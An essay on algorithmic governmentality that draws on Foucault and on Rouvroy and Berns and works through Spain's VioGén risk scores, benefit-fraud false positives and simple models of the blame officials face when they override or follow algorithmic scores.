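# Algorithmic governmentality and the gradual erosion of human decision-making authority

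## What did Foucault mean by governmentality, and how do predictions enter government?

Algorithmic governmentality means using the automated collection and analysis of large amounts of data to steer people's possible behaviour in advance. The legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns developed the idea, taking the word "governmentality" from the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984). For Foucault, it meant the ways of reasoning and the techniques by which people guide their own and others' conduct. The phrase is now used in discussions of police forces, courts, job centres and welfare offices that use software to estimate what a person will probably do, and then act on the estimate. In many of these places a person still signs off on the decision, and much of the dispute is about how much authority that person really has.

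Spain's police sign many such decisions. Since July 2007 they have used a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner is to suffer it again. An officer asks her about matters such as weapons, money problems and any controlling behaviour by the man, then enters the answers. Software turns them into a score and a risk level, and her protection depends on the level. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers check on her discreetly from time to time if the level is low, and if it is at the top of the scale they may give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her house. Police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments by January 2025, when the Ministerio del Interior set out the current protocol in *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

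Officers may override the result and are trained to do so when the evidence calls for it. They accept it about 95% of the time, officials told the New York Times, whose investigation The Star published as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) traces that figure to a 2014 study, so it describes the original software and may not hold for VioGén 2, whose protocol took effect in June 2025.

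Suppose an officer gets the result "low" for a woman and signs without changing it, so she gets an occasional check and no guard. The officer could have raised the level, but other people had already written the questions, set the weight of each answer and chosen the measures for each level. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, concludes that the system decides. Foucault's vocabulary is useful here because he was interested in power over people who remain free to act otherwise.

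### Law, discipline and security

Foucault opened *Security, Territory, Population*, his 1977–78 course at the Collège de France, with what he called a childish example, a rule against stealing. He described three ways authorities can enforce it. The first is law: they forbid theft and set a penalty such as a fine, banishment or hanging. The second is discipline: they keep the prohibition but also watch people before any theft occurs, and afterwards put the thief in a prison where labour and moral instruction are supposed to change him.

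Officials who govern through security ask how many thefts to expect in a town, among a particular class of people, and whether a famine or a harsher penalty would change the number. They compare the cost of theft with the cost of repression and ask whether to tolerate a little more of one to have less of the other. To them, a theft is one of a series of probable events. They still ask whether an act is permitted, but they also look for an acceptable average and a range around it that theft must not exceed.

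Foucault drew the same contrast using responses to disease. Medieval authorities excluded lepers by law and ritual. Plague regulations divided a town and specified when its inhabitants could go out, what they could eat and when they had to open their doors to inspectors. With smallpox inoculation in the eighteenth century, the problem became statistical: how many people caught the disease, at what age, how many died, and what risk the inoculation itself carried.

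Foucault argued in the same lecture that security needs more legislation and more surveillance to make it work, so prediction does not replace the earlier forms of power. VioGén fits this description fairly well. It is backed by a 2004 statute, and judges issue restraining orders. Police interview the women again at intervals and monitor the men. They also use the risk levels to spread a limited number of officers over many cases. Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, reports 106,992 active cases at the end of October 2026, of which 89,541 were low risk, 16,405 medium, 1,026 high and 20 extreme.

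Foucault's concept of security can cover a VioGén score, which concerns one woman and one man, as well as smallpox tables, which describe a population. His own list of security questions includes whether a particular culprit will offend again, and he counts the prison's concern with the risk of relapse as a mechanism of security inside a disciplinary institution. A risk score does the same thing with more arithmetic, applying what happened across many past cases to the current one.

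Foucault introduced the word "governmentality" a few weeks into the course, when he remarked that "a history of governmentality" would have been a more accurate title. As Shapiro (2019) points out in *Foucault, Neoliberalism, Algorithmic Governmentality, and the Loss of Liberal Culture*, Foucault's terms kept changing in these years, from biopower to security to governmentality and finally to "government", so we can't expect a single fixed definition. His first definition covers the institutions, procedures, calculations and tactics that make possible a kind of power that targets the population and uses the apparatuses of security as its technical means. He also wanted to include an older, wider sense of governing. In the lecture published as *Governmentality* (1978), he went back to sixteenth-century writers who asked how to govern oneself and one's children as well as how a prince should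 govern a state.

Foucault worked out that wider sense in *The Subject and Power* (1982). He drew on the double meaning of the French verb *conduire*, which means to lead and, in its reflexive form, to behave. To govern, he wrote, is "to structure the possible field of action of others". Power in his sense works on what people do and requires that they could do something else, whereas violence works on a body and closes off its possibilities. He therefore did not count the physical constraint of a slave in chains as a power relationship.

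The officer with the low score is free to raise the level, and on Foucault's account that freedom is a condition of being governed. The ministry still guides the officer's conduct through a form, a number and a default, and through the officer it guides what happens to the woman and the man. But the account is so broad that a teacher's advice and a well-placed road sign also count as exercises of power, and it doesn't separate guidance that wrongs someone from guidance that helps. Describing VioGen as government in this sense therefore explains how it works on people, but it takes a further argument to show whether anyone has a complaint about it.

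### From past data to an action

A predictive system is software that estimates an unknown or future fact about a case from patterns in past data. Before the software is built, somebody has to choose the target, which is the fact to estimate. "Danger to this woman" could mean any new assault, a new assault that she reports, or an attempt to kill her, and these may have different warning signs. Spanish police run a separate assessment for potentially very serious or lethal violence. By Elia's figures, it had flagged 14,037 cases in October 2026, when only 1,046 active cases were at high or extreme general risk. Most of the flagged women must therefore have had a general risk level of medium or lower.

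With a target in hand, the designers collect past cases whose outcomes they know and look for traits that went along with the outcome. Each trait gets a weight. VioGén's formula, according to Eticas, is a weighted sum, which one can write as

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x records an answer (1 for yes and 0 for no, in the simplest case), each w is the weight of that answer, and s is the score. The psychologist long in charge of the system told AlgorithmWatch that items with a stronger link to repeat offending weigh more, and declined to disclose the exact formula.

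Police in the Basque Country use a simpler form whose scoring is public. A chief inspector explained in AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* that it has 20 questions, some worth one point and others up to three, for a maximum of 48. A total above 10 means medium risk, above 18 high, and above 24 severe. These are thresholds, values above which the institution acts differently. A woman with 18 points is rated medium risk, and one more one-point answer would move her to high risk although her situation has hardly changed.

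Where should a threshold go? Suppose the score has been converted into a probability p that the man will attack again, and suppose, generously, that protection always works. Let M be the loss when police leave unprotected a woman whom he then attacks, and F the cost of protecting a woman who would have been safe anyway. Protection is worth it when the expected loss from doing nothing exceeds the expected waste:

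p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If a missed attack is nine times as bad as needless protection, police should act when p is above 10%. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, they should act when p is above 1%. Past data can help estimate p, but they cannot supply M and F, which are judgements about what harm matters and how much money and police time to spend on preventing it. This is Foucault's question about whether to tolerate a bit more theft or a bit more repression.

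In October 2026 the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of Spain's VioGén system and its algorithms because only 1% of active cases were rated at high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). That figure alone does not show that the thresholds are too high, since grave violence might be that rare. The outcomes are better evidence. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed, the New York Times found that 55 had been scored at negligible or low risk. But about 85% of active cases in late 2024 were in the lowest levels, so killings were probably still rarer per case there than at higher levels, though the comparison is rough because it sets a snapshot of cases against deaths from many years. The ranking therefore seems to carry real information, but this does not show that the thresholds are in the right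 place.

The people who set the risk levels can also change them. VioGén 2 can no longer classify a woman as being at no risk, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Eticas found that 45% of cases had been at the old lowest level. On 1 December 2026 the acting interior minister announced a new police assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). Information that an officer learns from a woman affects the automatic score only if someone at the ministry has included a question about it and given it a weight.

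A prediction does not dictate how an agency acts on it, and a poor forecast can be a reason to help someone or to stop spending on them. Under VioGén, the women with the worst forecasts get the most protection. The Austrian employment service planned to give less support to job seekers with the best and worst forecasts than to those in between. The best group had a better than 66% chance of at least three months' work in the next seven months, and the worst had less than a 25% chance of at least six months' work in the next two years.

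Language models produce text by predicting how a text will continue. An agency gives the model a file and some instructions and gets back a summary, a recommended decision, or a finished letter with reasons in it, and there may be no score. The criteria that a scoring system sets through its target and threshold now lie partly in the instructions and partly in what the model learned in training, where they are much harder to find and challenge. An official who receives a score of "18 points" has to connect the number to the case in their own words, while one who receives a fluent refusal letter already has the reasons and must write new ones to disagree.

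### Who holds the authority

Human involvement comes in three degrees, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Where a person must approve, nothing happens until they accept or refuse. Polish job centres worked this way between 2014 and 2019. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights, software scored each piece of data about an unemployed person from 0 to 8, and the total determined the person's profile and the kinds of help they could apply for. Clerks could accept or refuse each profile, and early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they overrode just under 1 in 100.

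Where a person may intervene, the output takes effect unless someone changes it, so inattention has the same result as consent. When no person is involved, the software acts on the output itself, for instance by stopping a benefit payment once a score crosses the threshold. VioGén falls between the categories because an officer has to fill in the form, but the automatic level then stands unless the officer raises it.

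Official definitions of automated decision-making differ on how much human involvement they allow. The United Kingdom's Office for AI included both solely automated decisions and software that assists human judgement, according to Statewatch's *New technology, old injustice*. Spain's 2015 law on the public sector requires safeguards, including audits, only where no human takes part. Eticas' *Auditoria Externa del sistema VioGen* (2022) presents that limit alongside the 95% figure. VioGén falls outside the rule because an officer is involved, even though the officer rarely changes anything.

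The Spanish officer and the Polish clerk plainly had formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision. An acceptance rate alone cannot show whether they also had effective authority, the practical power to determine the outcome, whoever signs. Two officers might each leave 95 scores in 100 unchanged for different reasons. One studies every case and usually agrees with the software. The other never looks past the number and raises a few levels when a supervisor is watching. Only the second is deferring, that is, adopting the output because the system produced it, perhaps through automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. To tell them apart, one would have to change the score while keeping the woman's circumstances the same, and see whether the decision changed.

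So Eticas' conclusion that the system decides is stronger than the 95% figure supports. It also assigns authority to a weighted sum, which cannot judge how many women Spain has the resources to protect. If officers have given up effective authority, it has passed to the people who chose the questions, weights and cut-offs, and to the ministry, whose protocol makes certain protection measures compulsory at each level. Even an attentive officer who raises a level is choosing among sets of measures that someone else put together.

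The officer also sends the score, with the form, to the prosecutors and judges who will handle the case. Only a judge can issue a restraining order, and no police protocol determines the judge's conclusion, but the judge may use the score in deciding. AlgorithmWatch reports that judges in the Basque Country can disagree with the danger level that the police and the formula have already assigned.

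## How could a prediction system govern people without giving them orders?

*Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (Rouvroy and Berns, 2013) describes a way of governing in which institutions gather the traces people leave, look for patterns in them, and then change what people see, pay or can do before they have acted. Such systems don't need to ask anyone anything, unlike a VioGén assessment, which begins with an officer asking a woman what happened. In a later interview, *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*, Rouvroy (2020) said that this kind of government works through warnings, where older kinds worked through prohibition and obligation.

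Rouvroy and Berns divide the process into three stages (collection, correlation and action) that merge in practice. They argue that at each stage the institution acts without asking people to explain themselves.

### Collection, correlation, action

Governments collect data for security and to control spending, companies collect it to sell things, and people post much of it themselves. Institutions store it by default, often before anyone has decided what it is for. In the process, a purchase, a journey or a choice of word loses the context that gave it meaning. Rouvroy and Berns describe such data as traces people leave behind rather than information they hand over.

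A record that someone's phone was near a certain shop at four o'clock seems too trivial to fight over, and she can't foresee how it will be used. She therefore neither refuses nor meaningfully consents, whereas she would know what to object to if her diary went missing. Such records also seem free of deception, because nobody made them to communicate anything.

The next step is data mining, the automated search for correlations. Data mining ends with a hypothesis, whereas a statistician traditionally starts with one, say that debt makes benefit fraud more likely, and checks it against data. For example, the software might find that people who submit forms late at night commit fraud slightly more often. The agency can use that correlation without anyone having an explanation for it.

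Rouvroy and Berns contrast data mining with the "average man" of the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who was both a description and an ideal. People could compare themselves with him and object to the comparison. Rouvroy and Berns also draw on Alain Desrosières, a historian of statistics, who held that official figures rest on conventions about which cases to treat as equivalent. An unemployment rate depends on who counts as unemployed, so a dispute about the rate can become a dispute about the definition. In data mining, no such convention is visible, and the norm seems to come directly from reality without anyone having debated it.

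Such a system also leaves out people's own accounts of themselves. People can usually see the facts an institution holds about them as individuals, such as an address or a debt, but usually not the profile it applies to them. The profile is the set of correlated traits from which a system infers how they are likely to behave.

Rouvroy and Berns ask people to keep doubting correlations, to distinguish them from causes, and to watch for predictions that help bring about what they predict. They do not object to correlations as such, but they think politics must sometimes refuse to act on correlations alone, for instance when a society chooses to share a risk that it could have priced for each person.

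In the last stage, the institution acts on behaviour that it expects. Rouvroy and Berns give the example of a traveller who looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa leaving in three days and sees a price of €180. She finds nothing cheaper on other sites and returns half an hour later to a price of €230. The airline's software has profiled her as a "captive traveller", who needs the ticket and will pay more for it, and the sudden rise pushes her to buy before the price climbs further. On another computer with a different IP address, the ticket still costs €180. The airline doesn't order her to buy, but counts on her to do so by reflex. Rouvroy and Berns name no airline and report no test, so the example illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence of how common the practice is.

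Rouvroy and Berns say that a profiled customer gives something less than consent, which they call "adhesion by default." Because the profile is supposedly hers and is adjusted to her in real time, the seller proceeds as though she had already accepted whatever follows from it. Rouvroy and Berns even suggest that not wanting to be governed in this way could come to look like not wanting to be oneself.

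Much of the theory compares statistical norms with law. A legislature publishes a rule before anyone applies it, and a person can read the rule, break it and take the punishment. A statistical norm has no published text and changes with the behaviour it is drawn from. An institution can apply it by changing people's surroundings so that disobedience becomes unlikely. For example, a station gate could stay shut for anyone whose profile suggests fare-dodging. With no fare-dodger to punish, no defendant could argue in court that the fare was unjust. Rouvroy and Berns see this as close to Foucault's mechanisms of security, which also act on probable events.

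They think that each person now has a "statistical double", that institutions need only this double to act effectively, and that the person has no relationship with it. This worries them more than privacy does. A believer in the confessional had to examine her conscience, and a defendant in court has to present herself as someone with rights and reasons, but a person being profiled has to do neither. On this view, subjectivation becomes rarer. This is the process by which a person becomes someone who reflects, judges and answers for what they do.

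They make this claim more carefully than some of their readers do. They reject the idea that the individual is simply dissolving, since many people work almost obsessively at being someone on social networks. They also accept that surroundings that spare people trivial choices might free their minds for better things.

### Data behaviourism and the slowness of courts

Rouvroy (2013), in *The end(s) of critique*, calls the way of knowing behind such prediction systems "data behaviourism". It means producing knowledge about people's future preferences, attitudes and behaviour from data, without considering their motives or anything they say about themselves. The name recalls behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain conduct through stimulus and response, without reference to the mind.

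*The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016) opens with a 2014 talk in which Rouvroy imagines a life insurer that searches online forums where victims of domestic violence ask for help. The insurer could work out which customers were more likely to die early and charge them more, or refuse to cover them. A woman who asked for advice would be giving the insurer evidence that she would be expensive to cover. Spanish police use a similar prediction to decide whom to guard. The insurer and the police might estimate the same risk and differ only over who should bear the cost of the violence. Rouvroy objects that pricing each person's risk "objectively" settles who bears that cost while appearing only to measure risk.

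Rouvroy instead defends legal procedure, including the slowness and after-the-fact judgment that people usually complain about. She thinks the delay gives people time to put what happened into words and to challenge the norm itself. For example, a welfare agency might accuse a claimant of fraud because money appeared in her bank account. At a hearing, she can explain that her sister lent it to her. She can also argue that a loan from a sister should not count as income, a question that more data about her could not settle.

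Rouvroy calls the autonomous legal subject a useful fiction, and her argument does not assume that people are fully rational or know their own minds. She thinks people become subjects partly by having to give an account of themselves to others. If she is right, a claimant who never gets a hearing loses a chance to do this, as well as a chance to correct a mistake. This view also explains why she expects little from tools that let people inspect their data, since someone who can see her whole profile still needs a time and a place to dispute it.

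The comparison makes law look somewhat better than it is. A claimant may wait months for a hearing or never ask for one, and a woman in danger tonight cannot wait for one. *The Ghost in the Legal Machine* (Harkens, 2018), a theoretical article on algorithms in legal practice, draws on earlier research to describe courtroom truth as something lawyers negotiate under deadlines, where the best legal point is the one that works. An agency could also combine software with legal procedure by letting software select cases and a tribunal hear them. Rouvroy's defence would then apply to how the agency treats the claimant between the time the software flags her case and the hearing, and to whether she gets a hearing at all.

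### False positives

Rouvroy and Berns claim that in the prevention of fraud, crime or terrorism, nobody will ever treat false positives (cases the system flags wrongly) as failures. They say such systems screen rather than diagnose, so the aim is to miss no real case, however many wrong ones are flagged too. Errors also don't discredit the system, in their account, because they go back into the data and refine the model.

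Take 100,000 benefit claimants, of whom 1% commit fraud, and a system that flags 90% of the fraudsters and 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No fraud | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The share of flags that are right is

900 / (900 + 4,950) ≈ 15%

The system catches most fraudsters and wrongly flags only a small share of honest claimants, but honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so most of the people it flags are honest.

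Whether 15% is a bad result depends on what the agency does next. If a caseworker reads each flagged file and quietly closes the innocent ones, the system is useful, because fraud is about fifteen times as common among flagged claimants as among all claimants. If the agency stops payments as soon as a claimant is flagged, about 85% of the people who lose their income have done nothing wrong. Doctors follow a positive screening test with a diagnostic one, and an agency that stops payments on a flag skips that step.

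The claim that false positives never count is too strong if taken literally. As with police protection, the agency has to weigh one kind of error against the other. Acting on every flag is justified only if missing a fraudster is more than 5.5 times as bad as wrongly flagging an honest claimant (4,950 / 900 = 5.5). An agency that gave false positives no weight would do best to flag all 100,000 claimants, since it would then miss no fraudsters. Agencies with limited staff can't do this, so they count wrong flags at least as wasted hours, but they can easily ignore the harm to a claimant who misses her rent. It is more plausible that false positives count as failures to the extent that the people who set the threshold bear the consequences. Compensation or an effective appeal could then change how much they count.

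Rouvroy adds in a note to her 2013 chapter that the proportion of false positives will be impossible to assess when a system prevents the event it predicts. If police guard a woman and nobody attacks her, the forecast may have been wrong or the guard may have worked. This is a real difficulty for prevention but much less of one for detecting fraud in claims already made, because investigators can check them. Even for prevention, "impossible" is too strong. Women just below and just above a threshold on the Basque police scale are probably in almost the same danger but get different responses. Comparing later attacks across many such cases would give some idea of how much the extra protection achieves, and therefore how many attacks would have happened without it.

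Rouvroy and Berns are still partly right about the asymmetry. The press investigation into VioGén counted missed cases, in which women died after receiving low scores. It is much harder to notice when police monitor a man who would never have attacked anyone. But outsiders have exposed false positives elsewhere. As Harkens recounts, the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores that a private company supplied to courts in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters found that the scores wrongly marked black defendants as future offenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants. To do this, they needed the scores and a record of what the defendants went on to do.

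### Are the norms absent or hidden?

Somebody decided that the welfare agency should look for fraud, though it could have used much the same data to look for people who receive less than the law entitles them to. Somebody also decided to accept 4,950 wrong flags in order to get 900 right ones. Both decisions set norms that did not come from the data.

Rouvroy and Berns acknowledge that calling this government "a-normative" does not mean that the systems appear independently of human intentions. They add in a footnote that even the most autonomous machines carry their designers' expectations and world views. In the 2014 talk, Rouvroy went further, describing the cleaning and ranking that data scientists must do before "raw" data exist. The charitable reading is therefore that the norms only seem to come from reality, because the choices behind them are hidden.

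If the norm is hidden, as the weaker reading holds, a critic can argue with the official who approved it, and there may be a document that a court could order the agency to disclose. Rouvroy's conclusion that algorithmic government "eradicates the conditions of critique" needs something closer to the stronger reading, that there is no norm, and her own evidence doesn't support that reading. But part of the original claim survives, because officials may choose the target and then accept whatever correlations help to predict it. A claimant who asks why submitting a form at midnight counts against her may learn only that submitting at that hour was correlated with fraud in the past, since no one chose that rule for a reason.

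The theory also fits some systems much better than others. Online advertising comes close, since it collects data constantly and its profiles change by the minute. VioGén's questionnaire and the Basque police's published points fit less well, because disputing them is similar to disputing an ordinary administrative rule.

Warnsholdt (2021), in *Wie ist Geschichte a priori möglich?*, gives another reason to think critique is in trouble. Critique needs an open future because its task is to show that things could be otherwise. Conventional forecasts leave the future open by assigning probabilities, whereas algorithmic prediction is supposed to identify particular future events. Her title comes from Kant's joke that a soothsayer can know history in advance by bringing about the events he foretells. The joke applies to predictions that help to make themselves true. But when a fraud flag is right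 15% of the time, guilt is still an open question, and officials are the ones who settle it if they treat the flag as a finding.

### What is new about it, and does it have to work?

Rouvroy contrasts algorithmic government with neoliberal government, which encourages people to run their lives like small businesses and keep improving their performance. She argues that neoliberalism produces the subjects it needs, while algorithmic government produces none. Harkens disagrees, and sees algorithms as ideal tools for what the sociologists Peter Miller and Nikolas Rose call "government at a distance", in which calculations made in one place guide action in another without direct command. On this account, people under neoliberal government only have to take part in the market with some knowledge of themselves, which need not be accurate.

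Car insurance supports Harkens's view. Some insurers put a box in the car that records how the customer drives, and offer careful drivers better terms. A driver who knows about the box has a reason to brake more gently, and she may start to think of herself as a low-risk person. The profile reaches her and changes how she behaves. Rouvroy's description better suits a welfare claimant whom an agency flags without telling her. The disagreement seems to depend on whether people know about the score and can change it, which varies between systems. Rouvroy's position may also have changed. In the subtitle of *La gouvernementalité algorithmique* (2016), Rouvroy asked whether algorithmic governmentality is a radicalisation of capitalism and neoliberalism, and in the 2020 interview she traced the appetite for personalised services to neoliberal individualism.

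Rouvroy and Harkens also disagree about the importance of accuracy. Rouvroy asks what people lose when they no longer have to interpret and evaluate events for themselves, and she writes that whether algorithms produce valid predictions is not crucial to that question. Harkens thinks it is crucial to expose inaccuracies because critique can begin there. For example, Harkens suggests that a lawyer might let the other side introduce algorithmic evidence in order to challenge its accuracy at trial.

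Because Rouvroy sets aside whether predictions are valid, her argument applies even to a perfect system, and an agency can't answer it by improving its software. A claimant who did commit fraud may still be owed a chance to explain why. Some systems also succeed without being accurate. Harkens describes the automated auctions in which advertisers bid to show an advertisement while a web page loads. A cheap, rough profile may serve an advertiser better than an expensive, precise one, so the market can keep running on guesses that are often wrong.

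But her argument has considerable drawbacks. It doesn't distinguish the 4,950 honest claimants from the 900 fraudsters, although the honest ones have a complaint that the fraudsters lack. It also doesn't establish whether the loss she describes is worth accepting. If a risk score prevents killings, judging that requires comparing this benefit with whatever officers lose by interpreting less for themselves, and nobody can make the comparison without knowing whether the score works.

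The larger problem is that some of Rouvroy's claims about power depend on accurate prediction. An institution can make disobedience unlikely by adjusting people's surroundings only if it anticipates their behaviour fairly well. If the airline's software is wrong to treat the traveller as captive, she refuses to pay €230 and takes the train. A welfare agency with a bad model can still do enormous harm by withholding money, but that is a familiar kind of power and doesn't depend on accurate prediction. Rouvroy can therefore argue that people deserve a hearing without considering accuracy, but to show that algorithmic government forestalls disobedience, she needs evidence that its predictions are good enough to do so.

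### When the system talks back

Rouvroy and Berns described data as signals without meaning, which institutions process without appealing to anyone's understanding. Language models make that description seem dated, at least on the surface. A claimant can now type her whole story into a chatbot and receive replies in sentences, including follow-up questions and reasons. She also provides this information deliberately, whereas their theory was about traces that people leave without thinking.

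Lagdameo (2025), in *Digital Governmentality*, applies Foucault to systems such as ChatGPT and argues that they form subjects by shaping behaviour and influencing what counts as true or relevant in everyday life. He sees these systems as continuous with older techniques of discipline and population management. His argument contradicts the claim that algorithmic governmentality produces no subjects, and it seems plausible. For example, someone who regularly asks a chatbot how to word a complaint probably picks up a view of what a reasonable complaint sounds like.

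In *From rule of law to rule of algorithm*, Kingsmith (2026) argues that generative AI breaks with earlier predictive systems, which classified and ranked citizens, because it constructs the informational environment in which they act. Kingsmith expects its opacity to make public bodies harder to hold to account, and synthetic content to fragment the shared facts on which deliberation depends. However, Rouvroy and Berns's 2013 theory already included acting on people's surroundings as its third stage, and they mentioned the fear that filtered information would radicalise opinions and destroy common experience. The break may therefore be smaller than Kingsmith suggests, though a system clearly has more control over material it writes than over material it only selects.

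Razinsky (2026), in *Self and others in algorithmic governmentality*, is closer to the original argument. He argues that personalised services seem to put each person at the centre but do not address the person as such. They interpret her through other people's data, while those other people disappear from her view. His essay is about algorithmic personalisation in general, and it applies only partly to chatbots. A chatbot's answers draw on the writing of many strangers whom the user never meets, but they also respond to what she has just said, unlike a list of recommended products.

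These arguments are theoretical, and none rests on measurements of what happens to people who use such systems. Rouvroy's defence of the hearing can still be applied to a chatbot. She cares about people giving an account of themselves to one another, so letting a claimant speak to a chatbot would meet her standard only if what the claimant said could change the decision and someone had to answer the claimant.

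If the agency's chatbot takes her statement politely while a separate fraud score determines whether she gets paid, the agency has bypassed her just as Rouvroy and Berns describe, and the conversation makes this harder to notice. If a language model instead reads her statement and recommends a decision based on it, her words affect the recommendation, which they did not in the 2013 theory. But she can't tell which of them mattered or whether different wording would have done better. Becker (2026), in *Truth, text, and technology*, argues that the deeper threat from language models is to the relationship that citizens and institutions have through texts, on which democratic states under the rule of law depend. A refusal letter used to imply that an official had reached a conclusion and could defend it. If a model wrote the letter and the official only signed it, the claimant may be disputing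 a conclusion that nobody at the agency ever reached.

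## How does a score that officials may ignore become binding in practice?

An official who thinks a score is wrong may have good reasons to leave it alone. If she changes it and is wrong, people may blame her more than if she had accepted it. Changing it may take an hour she doesn't have, or count against her when her supervisor reviews her work. And if the software has already filled in the decision, she may never form her own view. She keeps her formal authority, but these pressures can remove much of her effective authority, even if she doesn't tend to over-trust machines.

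### Blame for overriding and blame for following

The legal scholar Harry Surden imagined a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can cite the score the judge disregarded, whereas a judge who follows the score can cite it in her defence. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) discuss this scenario in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, along with a real example. A school therapist said he would be unlikely to go against a system's warning that a pupil might be suicidal, because he could be held liable.

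A simple model shows how strong this pressure could be. Let q be the official's own estimate of the chance that the score is wrong. Suppose a mistaken override costs her 5 units of blame and mistaken compliance costs her 1, and nobody blames her for a decision that turns out well. These numbers are only illustrative. Her expected blame is 5 × (1 − q) if she overrides the score and 1 × q if she follows it, so overriding pays only if

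q > 5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 83%

| Chance that the score is wrong | Expected blame for overriding | Expected blame for following |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 83% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An official who thinks each of ten scores has a 70% chance of being wrong would expect seven to be wrong and three to be right. If she follows all ten, she makes seven mistakes and receives 1 unit of blame for each, or 7 in total. If she overrides all ten, she makes only three mistakes but receives 5 units for each, or 15 in total. She therefore protects herself by following scores she thinks are probably wrong, and the agency gets more than twice as many bad decisions. If both kinds of mistake brought equal blame, the chance of error above which overriding protects her would fall to 50%, and she could do what she thinks is more likely to be right.

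The formula has the same form as the earlier rule for when police should protect a woman, p > F / (F + M). In that rule the harms fell on the woman and the public, but here they fall on the official, so there is no reason to expect the official's cut-off to match the one the public would want.

Some mistakes also stay invisible. If a judge follows a high score and detains a man who would not have offended, he never gets the chance to prove the score wrong. The judge then takes no blame for mistaken compliance, so the cut-off becomes 5 / (5 + 0), or 100%, and she never overrides a high score. With a low score, the invisible mistake is to override it and detain a man who would not have offended. If she takes no blame for that, and the blame for a wrongful release is still 1, the cut-off is zero and she should override the score at the slightest doubt. Blame therefore pushes her towards whichever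 decision leaves its mistakes invisible, even if that means overriding the score. In bail and sentencing, that decision is usually to lock the person up.

### Does the public blame officials this way?

Ozer and colleagues tested the assumption about blame in two preregistered survey experiments. Respondents read about a judge deciding whether to give probation to a man who had repeatedly driven drunk. In every version, the judge releases the man, who drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decides alone. In the others, the judge has advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either accepts advice to release the man or rejects advice to jail him. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge, from 1 to 10.

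The first experiment pooled two representative American samples, one of 923 respondents (after excluding those who failed attention checks) and one of 1,842. In the model, rejecting the algorithm's advice to jail the man is a mistaken override, with a penalty of 5, and accepting its advice to release him is mistaken compliance, with a penalty of 1. Respondents blamed a judge who rejected advice to jail him about 6% more than a judge who decided alone, and a judge who accepted advice to release him 9% more. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of whether the advice came from software, a person or both.

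This contradicts the model in two ways. First, respondents did not penalize the judge noticeably more for mistaken overrides than for mistaken compliance, so the cut-off for a judge who cared only about these respondents would be near 50%. Second, respondents blamed the judge no less when the algorithm had recommended release, although they blamed the algorithm too. The effects were small and did not change whether respondents would vote for the judge.

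In the second experiment, 1,423 of 3,656 people passed the attention checks, and the researchers kept only three versions: no advice, accepted algorithmic advice, and rejected algorithmic advice. Blame again rose slightly whether the judge accepted or rejected the advice, but this time neither increase was statistically significant. But when the judge rejected the advice, respondents who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted experts least. A judge who answers mainly to people who trust experts might therefore face something closer to Surden's scenario.

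Ozer and colleagues also found some evidence that respondents saw following the algorithm as an abdication of the judge's duty. Many wanted the judge to rely more on their own judgement, and one wrote that judges "hold the office". The researchers estimate that this attitude accounted for about 66% of the extra blame for agreeing with the algorithm. But that is two-thirds of a very small effect, less than 2% of the blame scale, and the researchers warn that the result isn't especially robust.

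The experiments are good evidence against a 5-to-1 ratio in American public opinion about judges who wrongly release someone. They could not test opinion about needless jailing, because nobody can know what a jailed person would have done if released. The respondents also had no power over the judge's career, and an official may worry much more about a supervisor, a disciplinary panel or a newspaper. Officials also act on the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame they would get. One interpretation of bail decisions in Kentucky is that judges expect a recommendation to reduce the blame they face.

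Inside an agency, the rules affect who gets the blame. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) draws on Max Weber's account of officials who set aside their own convictions and carry out orders. In exchange, they carry little or no blame for their work as long as they comply with the organisation's rules. If the rule is to follow the score unless there is a documented reason not to, an official who follows a bad score has complied, while one who overrides a good score has to defend herself. It seems quite possible that the penalty for a mistaken override would be five times the penalty for mistaken compliance. But an agency could also discipline officials who sign without reading the file, which would increase the penalty for mistaken compliance. For this reason, the paper argues that gaps in responsibility result from how the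 technology and the institution are designed, and are not an inevitable effect of AI. The argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule agencies usually adopt.

### Time and extra work

An official may be able to follow a score with one click, but to override it she might have to read the whole file, telephone the claimant, write a justification and get a manager's approval, whether or not she is right about the score.

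We can add the work to the model as a cost e, measured in the same units as blame. Overriding now pays only if

q > (5 + e) / (5 + 1)

With e = 1, the right-hand side is 100%, so she would never override, even if she were certain that the score was wrong. The work of overriding can also discourage overrides when both mistakes bring equal blame. If each mistake brings 1 unit of blame and an override takes work equivalent to half a unit, the cut-off is (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 1), or 75%.

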